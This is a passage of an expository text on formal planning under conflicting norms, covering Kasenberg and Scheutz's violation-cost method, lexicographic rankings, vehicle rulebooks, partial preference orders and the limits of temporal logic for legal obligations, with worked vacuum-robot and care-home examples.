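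Value iteration solves such equations by starting from a guess for every V and recomputing the right-hand side until the values stop changing. On its own, it would fail with norms that require something to keep happening. Suppose the robot must keep returning to its dock forever (G F *docked*), and every visit takes time away from cleaning. Delaying the next visit by one more step always saves cleaning time, and no single step breaks the norm, so value iteration would choose never to dock. The planner therefore still needs accepting end components. Because norms can be suspended, such components now exist even when the norms conflict. Kasenberg and Scheutz proceed as follows.

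1. They find the accepting end components of the product MDP.
2. They treat each one as a small MDP and use value iteration to find the lowest expected cost of staying inside it forever.
3. They make sure that the agent visits the states it has to visit. One way is to take the cheapest action with probability 1 − ε and a random permitted action otherwise. In practice, they got better results by discarding all but the cheapest actions and looking for accepting end components among what was left. This was enough in every domain they tried.
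4. They run value iteration again over the whole product. States inside the components start from the values already found, and all others start from the maximum cost, (w₁ + … + wₙ)/(1 − γ). States from which the agent can't reach any accepting end component keep that maximum, so the agent avoids them.

All of this happens once, before the agent acts.

Minimising violation cost can change which policy an agent chooses even when no norms conflict and some policy would probably satisfy them all. Suppose one policy obeys a norm with probability 0.9 and otherwise breaks it at every step, while another always breaks it at the first step and never again. Maximum-probability planning picks the first. With γ = 0.99, the first policy has an expected cost of 0.1 × 100w = 10w and the second has a cost of w, so an agent that minimises violation cost picks the second. The two methods are sure to agree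 only when some policy can satisfy all the norms with probability 1.

### Reinterpreting the past

To look up its next action, the agent must know its current product state, and that depends on which steps it has suspended so far. Kasenberg and Scheutz let it revise those decisions after every step. The agent keeps a list of all the product states that are consistent with what has actually happened, each with the cost C of the cheapest series of norm actions that leads there. At time t it picks the product state with the smallest value of

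C + γᵗ⁺¹ · (lowest expected future cost from that state),

leaving out those from which no accepting end component is within reach. It can update the list from the previous one, so the work per step does not grow as the history gets longer.

Suspending a norm at an earlier step can help the care-home robot. Give it the norm G (*asked* → F *delivered*), which requires it to eventually bring medicine whenever a patient asks. The automaton has a state for "nothing owed", which the run must visit infinitely often, and a state for "medicine owed". A patient asks once, at step 3. The robot doesn't suspend the norm, since it expects to deliver. At step 10 a wheel breaks and the robot can never move again. Suspending the norm from now on doesn't help, because the automaton would then stay in "medicine owed". So the robot treats the norm as suspended at step 3 instead. This costs 0.99³w, or about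 0.97w, and returns the automaton to "nothing owed", from which the robot can still comply with the norm later. Kasenberg and Scheutz have such cases in mind when they claim that their agents respond robustly to "unlucky" transitions.

### Four scenarios for a vacuum robot

Kasenberg and Scheutz implemented the method in BURLAP, a Java library for planning and reinforcement learning, and used a program called Rabinizer 3 to turn formulas into automata. They tested it on the simulated vacuum robot with γ = 0.99 and these weights:

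| Norm | Weight | Cost of breaking it at every step forever |
|---|---|---|
| N1: keep all rooms clean | 1 | 100 |
| N2: do not be damaged | 200 | 20,000 |
| N3: do not injure humans or allow them to be injured | 40,000 | 4,000,000 |
| N4: do not talk to humans while they are speaking | 5 | 500 |

The last column, which follows from the weights and γ, shows how far apart the norms are. A single step of damage now outweighs a room that stays dirty forever, and a single injury now outweighs permanent damage to the robot. The weights therefore work almost like a ranking of N1, N2 and N3 when a violation is certain and immediate. Violating the stronger norm can be preferable only if that violation is delayed or unlikely.

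In the first scenario, *Business As Usual*, the robot has only N1. If its battery ran out, it would break N1 at every later step, so it cleans both rooms for as long as it can and then suspends N1 while it recharges.

*The Puddle* adds N2 and a puddle of water in Room 1. If the robot leaves it alone, the puddle evaporates in three steps. Waiting costs

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² = 2.9701,

and vacuuming costs at least 200, the price of one step of damage. The robot waits. If the human makes a mess in Room 2 meanwhile, the robot goes there and cleans it up. The cost of N1 gives it no immediate reason to do so, since the rooms are not all clean as long as the puddle is there. But a mess left until later would keep N1 broken after the puddle had gone.

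In *Broken Glass*, the glass in Room 1 does not go away by itself, and for this scenario the robot cannot give a warning. The human, who starts in Room 2, walks in on the glass with probability 0.125 at the first step. Ignoring the glass for just one step has an expected cost of at least

1 × 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001,

against 200 for vacuuming it at once. The robot vacuums the glass and accepts the damage. If each entry counts as one step of injury, ignoring the glass forever would cost about 260,000. The decision hardly depends on the exact weight of N3. On the one-step comparison, any weight above 1,592 already favours vacuuming.

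*Interrupting Phone Calls* has the same glass, all four norms and a robot that can warn the human. To keep things simple, the human makes no new messes and stays in one room while on the telephone. The robot needs one step to reach the human, who is still talking at that point with probability 0.8. If it gives the warning and then leaves the glass where it is forever, the expected cost is

5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1/(1 − 0.99) = 3.96 + 100 = 103.96.

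This is less than the 200 for vacuuming or the 5,001 for doing nothing, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

Only 3.96 of that total is for the interruption. The other 100 is for a room that stays dirty forever, and it depends on the discount factor γ. With γ above roughly 0.995, a permanently dirty room would add about 200 by itself, and the robot would do better to vacuum the glass and take the damage. A designer who raised γ that far for technical reasons would also change the robot's moral decision. Kasenberg and Scheutz give no figure for the polite alternative of waiting until the call is over, although the human stays put until then. The robot's choice implies that waiting had a higher total, presumably because the human could walk off towards the glass before the warning came.

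Kasenberg and Scheutz call the implementation a proof of concept, which is fair. They ran it only in simulation, compared it with no other method, and did not ask people whether they found the robot's choices acceptable. According to Kasenberg's summary, they judged success by whether the results matched their own intuition about the right behaviour. They also chose the weights themselves, so the scenarios show that the algorithm finds the policy with the lowest total penalty for given weights, but not that anyone could find the right weights for a real household.

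The norms are also too simple to show what temporal logic adds. N1, N2 and N3 all have the form "always p", so each imposes a fixed penalty for every step at which p is false. As long as every call eventually ends, N4 also amounts to a fixed penalty for each step at which the robot and the human talk at once. An ordinary MDP with rewards of −1, −200, −40,000 and −5 for the four kinds of bad step would lead to the same decisions without automata. The method can do more than such rewards only when a norm depends on the past, as with the medicine that a patient asked for earlier.

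### Is a longer violation a worse one?

According to *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, the "critical assumption" behind violation cost is that the badness of a violation depends mainly on how long it lasts. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede there that this is probably false of real moral norms. A scratch and a fatal injury have the same violation cost if each makes *injured* true for one step, and one mess on the floor has the same cost per step as ten. The violation cost of a lasting injury depends on whether the modeller treats *injured* as true only at the moment of the accident or until the person recovers.

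For norms with memory, the measure doesn't even track duration. Suppose the patient in the care home asks for medicine once and never gets it. The cost doesn't grow with each step of waiting, because deleting the single step of the request makes the rest of the trajectory comply, as if nobody had asked. The total is about 0.97w, less than the cost of one dirty step at the start under a norm of equal weight. A designer could avoid this by writing the norm differently, for instance with a proposition that stays true as long as the patient is in need, but would first have to notice the problem.

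Kasenberg and Scheutz reply in the same paper that their approach is general enough to accommodate other notions of violation cost, but they do not work out an example. The claim seems plausible for simple changes, such as assigning a higher cost to a severe injury than to a slight one, since the planner only needs a cost for each transition of the product MDP.

### Discounting later wrongs

Without a discount factor, a robot that cleans most of the time and a robot that never cleans would both have infinite cost under N1, so the planner could not compare them. But with γ = 0.99, an injury to a human 528 steps from now counts for less than damage to the robot now. An injury 1,055 steps from now counts for less than one step of a dirty room now.

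Discounting also encourages the agent to postpone a costly duty. Delaying a violation of N2 by one step reduces its cost from 200 to 198. This saving is twice the cost of leaving a room dirty for that step, so a robot that had to damage itself to clean a room would keep waiting. In *Broken Glass* the danger to the human outweighs this effect, but the method does not guarantee that in general.

Kasenberg and Scheutz themselves call the validity of discounting future wrongs "debatable" and consider two alternatives. The agent could plan for a fixed number of steps, which would be just as short-sighted. Or it could minimise the average cost per step over an infinite future, but then no temporary violation would matter, because a finite number of bad steps doesn't change the average. The agent could injure someone once a day for a year, then stop, and its average cost would be the same as if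 it had never injured anyone. They suggest that a hybrid might work and leave it for future research.

Discounting the cost has an advantage that they do not mention. A discounted cost, like a discounted reward, changes only slightly when the agent's estimates are slightly wrong, so the planner avoids the fragility of maximum-probability planning for "always" norms. Whether this is desirable depends on the norm, because an agent that accepts a tiny risk at every step will eventually break the norm with probability one.

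### Unknown probabilities and apparent conflicts

All the costs above rest on the assumption that the agent knows the exact transition probabilities. Kasenberg and Scheutz point to existing work on temporal logic planning with unknown dynamics as a way to remove this assumption. They also mention partially observable and multi-agent environments, which their method does not cover.

An agent with an incomplete model may also see a conflict where there is none. A robot that has not yet discovered the broom cupboard may believe that it must either damage itself or leave the glass on the floor. Kasenberg, Sarathy and colleagues (2018), in *Quasi-Dilemmas for Artificial Moral Agents*, call a situation a "moral quasi-dilemma" when the agent does not know whether further planning or exploration would reveal a way to meet all its moral requirements. They argue that designers should build artificial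 moral agents to handle such cases. The method of suspending norms cannot do this, because it treats the model as complete and computes the least serious violation within it. The robot therefore has no reason to look for the cupboard.

### The number of norms

Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that their algorithm needs time and memory exponential in the number of norms and soon becomes intractable even for moderately large sets. In the product MDP, each norm multiplies the number of states by the size of its automaton, which is at least two for any norm that can be both obeyed and broken. Each norm also doubles the number of actions, because the agent can keep or suspend it. Four norms give 16 combinations of norm actions for every physical action. Twenty norms give more than a million combinations, and at least a million automaton states for each state of the original MDP, so the planner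 would have to handle around a trillion pairs of the two.

They suggested using heuristics to identify which norms are likely to matter in a given situation and planning with only those. A robot in an empty building could then ignore N3 and N4. They did not develop such a heuristic, and using one would introduce a risk, since a norm that the agent leaves out cannot influence its plan.

The planning problem can sometimes be made smaller without heuristics. For a norm of the form "always p", the agent should suspend the norm exactly when p is false, so a planner could drop the norm's automaton and the choice of whether to suspend it, and apply a penalty of w at each such step. The exponential growth is therefore avoidable for N1, N2 and N3, and is a real obstacle only when many norms depend on the past.

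Two years later, Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz used a simpler planner in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*. It combines weights with priorities and accepts only *safe* norms, for which any violation is certain after finitely many steps, and *co-safe* norms, for which any satisfaction is. For these norms, a finite-state machine can replace the Rabin automaton, and value iteration solves the whole problem without end components. The explanations assume deterministic environments. The planner still builds a product with one machine per norm, and in their presentation of the work they list it as "impractical for nontrivial domains", along with the assumption of perfectly known transitions.

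Research on reducing the size of the automata continues, as in *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning* (2025). Smaller automata would help, but when each norm has its own automaton, each new norm still multiplies the size of the problem, though by a smaller factor. Meanwhile, planners for autonomous vehicles have handled conflicts by ranking the specifications. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) does this for a car that must cross a lane boundary to pass a broken-down vehicle.

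## Conflicting norms: rankings in place of weights

A weighted sum allows violations of one norm to be traded against violations of another. In the previous section, interrupting a telephone call has weight 5 and a dirty step has weight 1, so the vacuum robot interrupts a call if that avoids six dirty steps. A designer can rule out such trades for grave norms by ranking the norms instead, so that no number of clean rooms can justify an injury.

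The usual ranking is *lexicographic*, like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Let v₁(τ), …, vₙ(τ) measure how badly a trajectory τ violates each norm, with the most important norm first. Then τ is better than τ′ if vᵢ(τ) < vᵢ(τ′) for the first norm i on which they differ. Suppose the robot ranks injury above damage and damage above dirt. Then a trajectory with a thousand dirty steps, (0, 0, 1000), is better than one with a single step of damage, (0, 1, 0).

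Planning proceeds level by level:

1. Find the lowest achievable violation of the first norm.
2. Discard every plan that exceeds it, and find the lowest violation of the second norm among the plans that remain.
3. Continue down the list. Each norm only breaks ties that all the norms above it have left.

Rankings and weights can also be combined. The survey *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) sorts safety rules into priority levels and gives each rule a weight, so that weights can settle conflicts within a level, as in the two principles that Kasenberg and Scheutz started from.

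### Least-violating planning

*Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013) covers robots whose actions have deterministic results. The planner takes a map of states and possible moves, a list of LTL formulas, and a reward for each formula. It looks for the trace whose satisfied formulas have the highest total reward.

Tůmová and colleagues build one automaton with a layer for each formula, which avoids testing every subset of the formulas separately, a method that can take 2ⁿ searches for n formulas. A run earns a formula's reward by passing through its layer, or skips the layer and forgoes the reward. The planner combines this automaton with the map and searches once for the best cycle that the robot can repeat forever. The search time is nearly proportional to the size of the combined model, which can still grow exponentially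 with the total length of the formulas.

If formula i of n has the reward 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ, the total reward reproduces a lexicographic ranking exactly. With four formulas, the rewards are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so satisfying the first formula earns more than satisfying the other three together. Even with twenty formulas, the highest reward is only 524,288.

They tested the planner on a simulated military rescue with three captured units and three unmanned vehicles. Each unit brought back to base earned 10 points, picking the units up in the right order earned 10, and each surviving vehicle earned 1, so all three vehicles together were worth less than one rescue. The planner sacrificed one vehicle and rescued two units, the most the scenario allowed, for a total of 32 points.

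The weakness is that a formula earns either its whole reward or nothing. Once a car has crossed a lane boundary to pass an obstacle, it has permanently violated "always stay in your lane" and has no reason to return. Two companion papers from 2013, *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules* (Tůmová, Hall and colleagues) and *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, avoid this by minimizing the time spent in violation. The second includes a test on an autonomous golf cart, which overtook a stalled vehicle and then returned to its own lane, although cutting through the oncoming lane would have been shorter.

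### When weights imitate a ranking

Weights that are powers of two reproduce a ranking when each formula counts once and nothing is uncertain. Violation cost, however, adds up over time, counts later violations less, and depends on chance. Kasenberg and Scheutz do not work out how closely their weights approximate a ranking, which depends on the weights themselves and the discount factor of 0.99.

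Leaving the rooms dirty forever carries a total penalty of 100. One immediate step of damage carries a penalty of 200, so the robot puts avoiding it first, as it would under a ranking. If the damage is certain to occur t steps later, its penalty is 200 × 0.99ᵗ, which is 101.0 at t = 68 and just under 100 at t = 69. Suppose that cleaning wears out a part whose failure is certain to damage the robot for one step. The robot leaves the rooms dirty forever if the failure would come 68 steps later, but cleans and accepts the damage if it would come 69 steps later. A robot that strictly ranked avoiding damage above cleaning would refuse to clean in both cases.

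Chance has the same effect as delay. An immediate violation of weight 200 costs less than 100 if its probability is below one half.

In general, let W be the total weight of all lower norms. For the weights to act like a ranking for violations up to T steps ahead, and for differences in probability as small as p, the higher norm needs a weight above

W / ((1 − γ) p γᵀ).

With γ = 0.99, T = 1,000, p = 1 and a lowest norm of weight 1, the second norm needs a weight of about 2.3 million, the third about 5 trillion and the fourth about 10¹⁹. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so it would lose the lowest norm's penalty entirely when adding it to the fourth's. No finite weights work for every T, because discounting makes the penalty for a sufficiently distant violation arbitrarily small. A planner that discounts within each level and then compares the levels lexicographically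 doesn't have this problem.

### Rulebooks for automated vehicles

A complete ranking requires a decision about every pair of norms. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes a format, used by the self-driving car company nuTonomy, that allows some pairs to stay unranked. In this format, a rule is any function that assigns each possible outcome a degree of violation, with zero for full compliance, and it can come from an LTL formula or from data. The rule against collisions, for example, can distinguish a scratch from a fatal injury by measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, whereas violation cost only counts time steps.

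A rulebook is a set of such rules with a partial order of priority. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-ranked rule less than y does. If the order is complete, this ranking is lexicographic.

In one of the paper's examples, a car approaches an obstacle. It can stay on a blocked path (a), squeeze past within its lane (b), or cross the lane boundary on a shorter (c) or longer (d) detour. Avoiding a blockage ranks highest and taking a short path ranks lowest. Lane keeping and keeping a safe distance from the obstacle rank in between, with neither having priority over the other. Options b, c and d are then all better than a, and c is better than d, but b is not comparable with c or d. Ranking lane keeping above distance gives the order b, c, d, a from best to worst, and the opposite ranking gives c, d, b, a.

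Developers can refine a rulebook by adding a priority, merging rules of equal rank, or adding a new rule below all the others. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these steps reverses an existing strict preference. A national regulator could therefore fix the most important priorities and leave the rest to manufacturers.

They tested several rulebooks on a Renault Zoe. In one test, the planner received false information that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, while the car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second. With braking limited to 3.5 metres per second squared, the car needed about 12.9 metres to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where the car would have more room to slow down before the impact. When collisions for which the car was at fault ranked above those caused by others, the planner kept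 the car in its lane, even though the impact there would be faster. This consequence of forbidding trades is disturbing, because under the second rulebook no reduction in impact speed could justify a collision for which the car was at fault.

The production code had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, down to not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in a dozen priority groups. Only human safety had an undisputed place, at the top. They treat the planner as a black box, and in practice developers had to complete the priority order before the car could plan. A rulebook also ranks outcomes, but an agent in a stochastic environment has to choose between probability distributions over outcomes.

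### Progress towards a formula, and the problem of tiny risks

Lacerda, Parker and Hawes (2015), in *Optimal Policy Generation for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications*, rank three objectives for planning in an MDP. Their planner takes the MDP, a cost for each action and one co-safe formula, which a finite run can satisfy whatever happens afterwards. It first maximises the probability of satisfying the formula, then maximises progress towards satisfying it, and finally minimises expected cost.

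Progress comes from the formula's automaton. An accepting state has distance 0. Any other state q has the distance

d(q) = the minimum of d(q′) + 1/k over the next states q′,

where k is the number of labels that take the automaton from q to q′. If no accepting state is within reach, the distance is the number of states in the automaton. The agent makes progress whenever it moves to a state with a smaller distance. The term 1/k reflects an assumption that a transition is easier if more labels allow it. Lahijanian, Almagor and colleagues, in *This Time the Robot Settles for a Cost*, instead measure partial satisfaction by assigning costs to violations.

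The test used a simulated office robot that had to visit three rooms without first blocking a fire exit. Each door was open with probability 0.9, so the best achievable probability of visiting all three was 0.9³ = 0.729. The direct route led into the fire exit with probability 0.2, so the planner chose a detour. If the robot found a door closed, it went to the nearest remaining room. The plan took an expected 11.8 minutes to carry out and about 9 minutes to compute. In *Nested Value Iteration for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications*, the same researchers reduced the computing time to about 10 seconds. They kept a separate table of values for each objective and consulted the table for a lower-ranked objective only when the values for the higher-ranked ones were exactly equal.

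Measuring progress works better when a door is closed than when a rule is broken. If the robot enters the fire exit before it has visited every room, the automaton moves to a state from which it can never accept. No further progress is possible, so the robot has no reason to check the remaining rooms. The distance also does not reflect how much each part of the task matters. In *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025), the designer instead supplies a series of increasingly demanding goals. The agent keeps considering all of them, because a goal that is out of reach now may become achievable after a lucky outcome.

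The same planner that sensibly takes a detour to avoid a 20 percent risk would also take any detour, however long, to avoid a risk of one in a billion. Suppose each step outside the dock gives the vacuum robot a one-in-a-billion chance of injuring someone, and staying docked gives it none. If the norm against injury ranks first, the robot never leaves its dock, so it never cleans. With Kasenberg and Scheutz's weight of 40,000, the risk adds at most 40,000 × 10⁻⁹ × 100 = 0.004 to the expected penalty, so the robot cleans.

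Two policies rarely carry exactly the same risk of violating the highest-ranked norm, so the lower-ranked norms may hardly ever influence the choice. If the agent has estimated its probabilities from data, a small error can make it prefer one of two policies that are in fact equally safe.

### Tolerances and probability bounds

One remedy is a *tolerance*. The planner keeps every policy whose probability of satisfying the top norm is within some margin of the best, then uses the next norm to choose among them. Another is a *probability bound*, where the planner keeps every policy that satisfies the top norm with at least a fixed probability. Lacerda and colleagues attribute a probability-bound method to Ding, Pinto and Surana (2013) and object that the designer has to supply the threshold beforehand.

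The care-home robot from earlier can obey its norm with probability at most 0.922. A bound of 0.95 therefore excludes every policy, whereas a tolerance always leaves at least the best one. But a tolerance doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety. If the best policy complied with probability 0.3, a planner with a tolerance of 0.05 would accept 0.25. A regulator who wants a guarantee needs a bound and a rule for when the agent can't meet it.

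Both remedies let the agent use up the whole allowance for any gain lower in the ranking, however small. Suppose the care-home robot must comply with probability at least 0.9 and then save time. It can still meet the bound if it chooses its route at random before setting out, taking the risky short route both ways with a probability of just under 0.08 and the long route otherwise. A tolerance that applies to each decision separately is even more dangerous. An agent that gives up 0.1 percent of its remaining chance of compliance at each of 1,000 decisions retains only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, of the original chance.

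*Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (2023) turns priorities into a dissatisfaction score and minimises its expected value. A tiny risk then has only a small effect, but the planner can again accept a grave violation to avoid minor ones. Tolerances and bounds allow the same trade-off within limits, because whoever sets the margin decides how much extra risk of injury to accept in exchange for clean rooms.

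### Partial orders over uncertain outcomes

Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2024) combine an incomplete ranking with an MDP in *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments*. They argue that people sometimes cannot rank two outcomes, such as harming one person and saving several lives, because the outcomes lack a common basis for comparison. Fu had studied such incomplete preferences in 2021 for plans of a fixed length.

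The input is an MDP and a partial order over formulas in LTL on finite traces. In the paper's example, a bee robot with a limited battery pollinates a garden. The best outcome, p₁, is to pollinate the tulips first and then another kind of flower. The worst, p₄, is to pollinate only orchids, only daisies or nothing. Between them are p₂ (two kinds of flower, but not tulips first) and p₃ (only tulips), which the owner does not rank against each other.

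The procedure first builds a *preference automaton*, which tracks the outcome so far and has an order on its states instead of accepting states. It then compares policies by their probabilities of ending in certain sets of outcomes. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every set and better on at least one. Rahmani and colleagues use three families of sets from order theory, which they call strong, weak and weak*. For the garden, the three families can give completely different results. Suppose policy A achieves p₁ and p₄ with probability 0.5 each, and policy B achieves p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ with probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2.

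| Set of outcomes | Policy A | Policy B | Families that include the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 0.5 | 0.2 | strong, weak |
| p₁ or p₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | strong, weak, weak* |
| p₁ or p₃ | 0.5 | 0.5 | strong, weak, weak* |
| p₁, p₂ or p₃ | 0.5 | 0.8 | strong, weak* |

Under the weak order A dominates B, under the weak* order B dominates A, and under the strong order neither dominates. The designer's choice of order therefore determines whether the robot gambles on the best outcome or avoids the worst one. The owner's preferences over flowers do not determine which order to use.

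Each set becomes one objective in a product MDP, and the planner searches for a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Rahmani and colleagues prove that such a policy is undominated in the chosen order. An earlier version, *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals* (2022), covered only the weak order and required the user to supply the automaton. Rahmani and colleagues demonstrated the method on a robot in a simulated grid.

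The method usually leaves many undominated policies, and the agent still has to pick one. A common way to choose is to maximise a weighted sum of the objectives, which requires weights again. The method also assumes that every run ends, so it does not cover norms that an agent must obey forever.

Later papers extend preference automata to several decision-makers. *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* (2025) does so for stochastic games, and *Privacy-preserving Nash Equilibrium Synthesis with Partially Ordered Temporal Objectives* (2025) does so for finding an equilibrium between agents with different preferences. All of this work requires someone to supply the preference order. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) studies how to learn that order from pairwise comparisons.

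## What a temporal formula leaves out of an obligation

Once a robot has entered a bedroom that it must never enter, the formula G ¬*bedroom* is false of its trajectory, whatever it does afterwards. The obligation to stay out still holds, as it did at the moment of entry. "Always p" describes a course of events, so it differs in meaning from "p is obligatory", which sets a standard that events can fail to meet.

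Kasenberg and Scheutz bridge this gap outside the logic, through the planner's penalties, and mention explicit operators for obligation only as possible future work. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues also use plain LTL, because they want formulas that directly state how the agent should behave. They explain that temporal deontic logics are for reasoning about which norms are in force. *Governing Governance* (2017) describes logics of this kind, in which an obligation can have a deadline and persists from one state to the next until someone discharges it.

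The difference hardly matters for a norm that stands alone, but many human rules refer to other rules:

- A contrary-to-duty obligation applies only once the agent has violated another obligation. The robot must not enter the bedroom, but if it does, it must apologise.
- A permission can act as an exception. The robot may enter the bedroom if the patient calls for help.
- A defeasible rule holds unless a stronger reason overrides it. The robot must be silent at night, but a fire overrides that.
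- Compensation makes up for a breach. A company that has collected personal data illegally may escape blame if it destroys the data unread.

Permissions are awkward in LTL. "The robot may enter" rules out no course of events, so the designer has no formula to add to the agent's norms and has to rewrite the prohibition on entering the bedroom, for example as G (*bedroom* → *called*). Adding a norm with a higher weight that requires the robot to enter whenever the patient calls would override the prohibition, but it would also turn the permission into a duty.

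### Governatori's privacy act

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that LTL might be unsuitable for real legal norms. His example is a fictional privacy act, based on Australian law, with three sections:

1. Collecting personal information is forbidden without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
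3. Collecting medical information is forbidden, unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

A company without a court order collects personal and medical information at the same time, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it excuses the illegal collection of personal information. But the company still broke the law by collecting medical information, because that is legal only when collecting personal information is permitted, and the company never had that permission. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, and they all agreed with this conclusion.

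To write the act in LTL, Governatori reads G as obligation. In deontic logic, something is permitted if its opposite is not obligatory, so "p is permitted" becomes ¬G ¬p, which is equivalent to F p. Compensation is harder to express. The condition "collection is forbidden and happens anyway" would become G ¬*collect* ∧ *collect*, which is a contradiction, so a duty that depended on it could never arise. He therefore defines a new operator, φ ⊗ ψ, which holds if φ always holds, or if φ fails at some step and ψ holds at that step or later. This gives him four formulas, and the company satisfies all of them.

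| Intended rule | Formula | Why the company satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Without an order, do not collect personal information; destruction compensates | ¬*order* → (¬*collect* ⊗ *destroy*) | It collects, then destroys |
| With an order, collecting is permitted | *order* → F *collect* | It has no order |
| If collecting personal information is forbidden, so is collecting medical information | G ¬*collect* → G ¬*medical* | It does collect, so the condition is false |
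| If collecting personal information is permitted, so is collecting medical information | F *collect* → F *medical* | It collects both |

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in this translation. "Permitted" does not mean "will eventually happen". Under the second formula, a court order has to lead to a collection, although a real order only allows one. Under the third, collecting personal information removes the ban on collecting medical information, even if the first collection was illegal. They propose formulas that classify whole runs instead:

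- fully compliant: G (*order* ∨ (¬*collect* ∧ ¬*medical*));
- weakly compliant: F (¬*order* ∧ *collect*) ∧ G (¬*order* ∧ *collect* → F *destroy*) ∧ G (¬*order* → ¬*medical*);
- violating: F (¬*order* ∧ (*medical* ∨ (*collect* ∧ ¬F *destroy*))).

Every run belongs to exactly one class. The company's run is a violation, as the lawyers said. Alechina and colleagues add that a real law would set a time limit for the destruction.

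Governatori had already conceded that his example defeats one formalisation, not LTL itself. He objects to formulas like these because a person must first do the legal reasoning, working out which norms apply when and which runs break them. He considers such after-the-fact analysis useless. That seems too harsh for a planner, which only has to identify the trajectories that comply. But the need for this reasoning is a real drawback when the law changes. Suppose the legislature decides that consent also permits the collection of personal information. It only has to add one clause, because section 3 refers to permission and not to court orders. In LTL, someone has to notice that the change also affects medical information, and then rewrite all three formulas.

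Adding an obligation operator does not solve the problem by itself, because, as Governatori points out, standard deontic logic has the same paradox. A company that has compensated for its offence is in a state that still counts as legal to some degree. If "permitted" means "true in at least one legal state", the original offence counts as permitted.

### One formula or two

An agent should prefer obeying a norm to breaking it and making amends, and once it has broken the norm, it should prefer making amends to doing nothing. Kasenberg and Scheutz's method, which lets an agent suspend norms for a penalty, can produce this order of preference, but only if the designer writes the duty to make amends (a contrary-to-duty obligation) as a separate norm. None of the vacuum robot's four norms is a contrary-to-duty obligation.

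Take the rule "do not enter; if you enter, apologise next", and let *enter* be true only at the moment of entry. As one formula, it is

G ¬*enter* ∧ G (*enter* → X *apologise*).

If the robot never enters, the second half is automatically true, so the whole formula is equivalent to G ¬*enter*, which doesn't mention an apology. If the robot enters at step 0, the planner skips that step, and the remaining steps contain neither an entry nor a duty to apologise.

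Now suppose the two halves are separate norms, with weights of 10 and 4. The planner skips step 0 for the first norm, but step 0 still counts for the second, so the robot owes an apology at step 1. With γ = 0.99, the violation costs are as follows.

| After entering at step 0, the robot | One formula of weight 14 | Two norms of weights 10 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| apologises at step 1 | 14 | 10 |
| apologises at step 2 | 14 | 13.96 |
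| never apologises | 14 | 14 |

With two norms, the robot apologises if doing so adds less than 4 to its other costs. In the middle row, an apology that is one step late still lowers the cost by 0.04, because skipping step 1 makes step 2 the "next" step after the entry. Apologising any later does not lower the cost, because skipping the entry itself has a lower cost.

Exceptions need extra care here. If the patient calls for help, the robot does nothing wrong by entering and owes no apology, so the designer has to write the exception into both norms:

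G (*enter* → *called*) and G (*enter* ∧ ¬*called* → X *apologise*).

Governatori makes the same distinction. A compensatory duty arises from a violation, not from the act alone. Otherwise, a company that collected data legally under a court order would have to destroy it.

### A norm that someone else can break

The vacuum robot's norm against interrupting, G (¬*talk* U ¬*talking*), has a different fault: a human who never hangs up violates it even if the robot stays silent. The norm's automaton accepts a run only if every call ends, so for an endless call the planner would have to suspend the norm at every step, for a total violation cost of 5/(1 − 0.99) = 500. A robot that talked over the human at every step would incur the same cost, so the norm gives the robot no reason to keep quiet during such a call, even though it is meant to prevent interruptions.

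The "weak until" operator W fixes this problem. φ W ψ holds if φ U ψ holds or if φ holds forever. With W in place of U, permanent silence carries no penalty, while permanent interruption still carries a penalty of 500. The norm then reduces to G ¬(*talk* ∧ *talking*), which has the simple form "always p".

### The normative supervisor

In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2021) keep the norms out of the planner and check them with a separate program. This program uses *defeasible deontic logic*, which has an obligation operator, three kinds of rule, and a priority order for rules that clash. Strict rules have no exceptions. Defeasible rules lead to their conclusion unless something blocks it. Defeaters can only block a conclusion, which makes them suitable for permissions.

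In this logic, "do not enter the bedroom" can be a defeasible rule, and "the robot may enter if the patient calls" a defeater. If the designer later decides that the robot must enter when called, they replace the defeater with a higher-priority defeasible rule and leave the original prohibition unchanged. The program classifies an action as obligatory if some rule for it applies and every applicable rule against it is overridden by a stronger one.

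The supervisor works with an agent that has already learned a policy. At each step,

1. it receives the current state and the list of possible actions;
2. it translates the state into facts and adds rules that link the norms to concrete actions (for example, that moving north now counts as entering the bedroom);
3. a theorem prover called SPINdle derives which actions are obligatory or forbidden;
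4. the supervisor removes the actions that don't comply, and the policy chooses the best of the rest;
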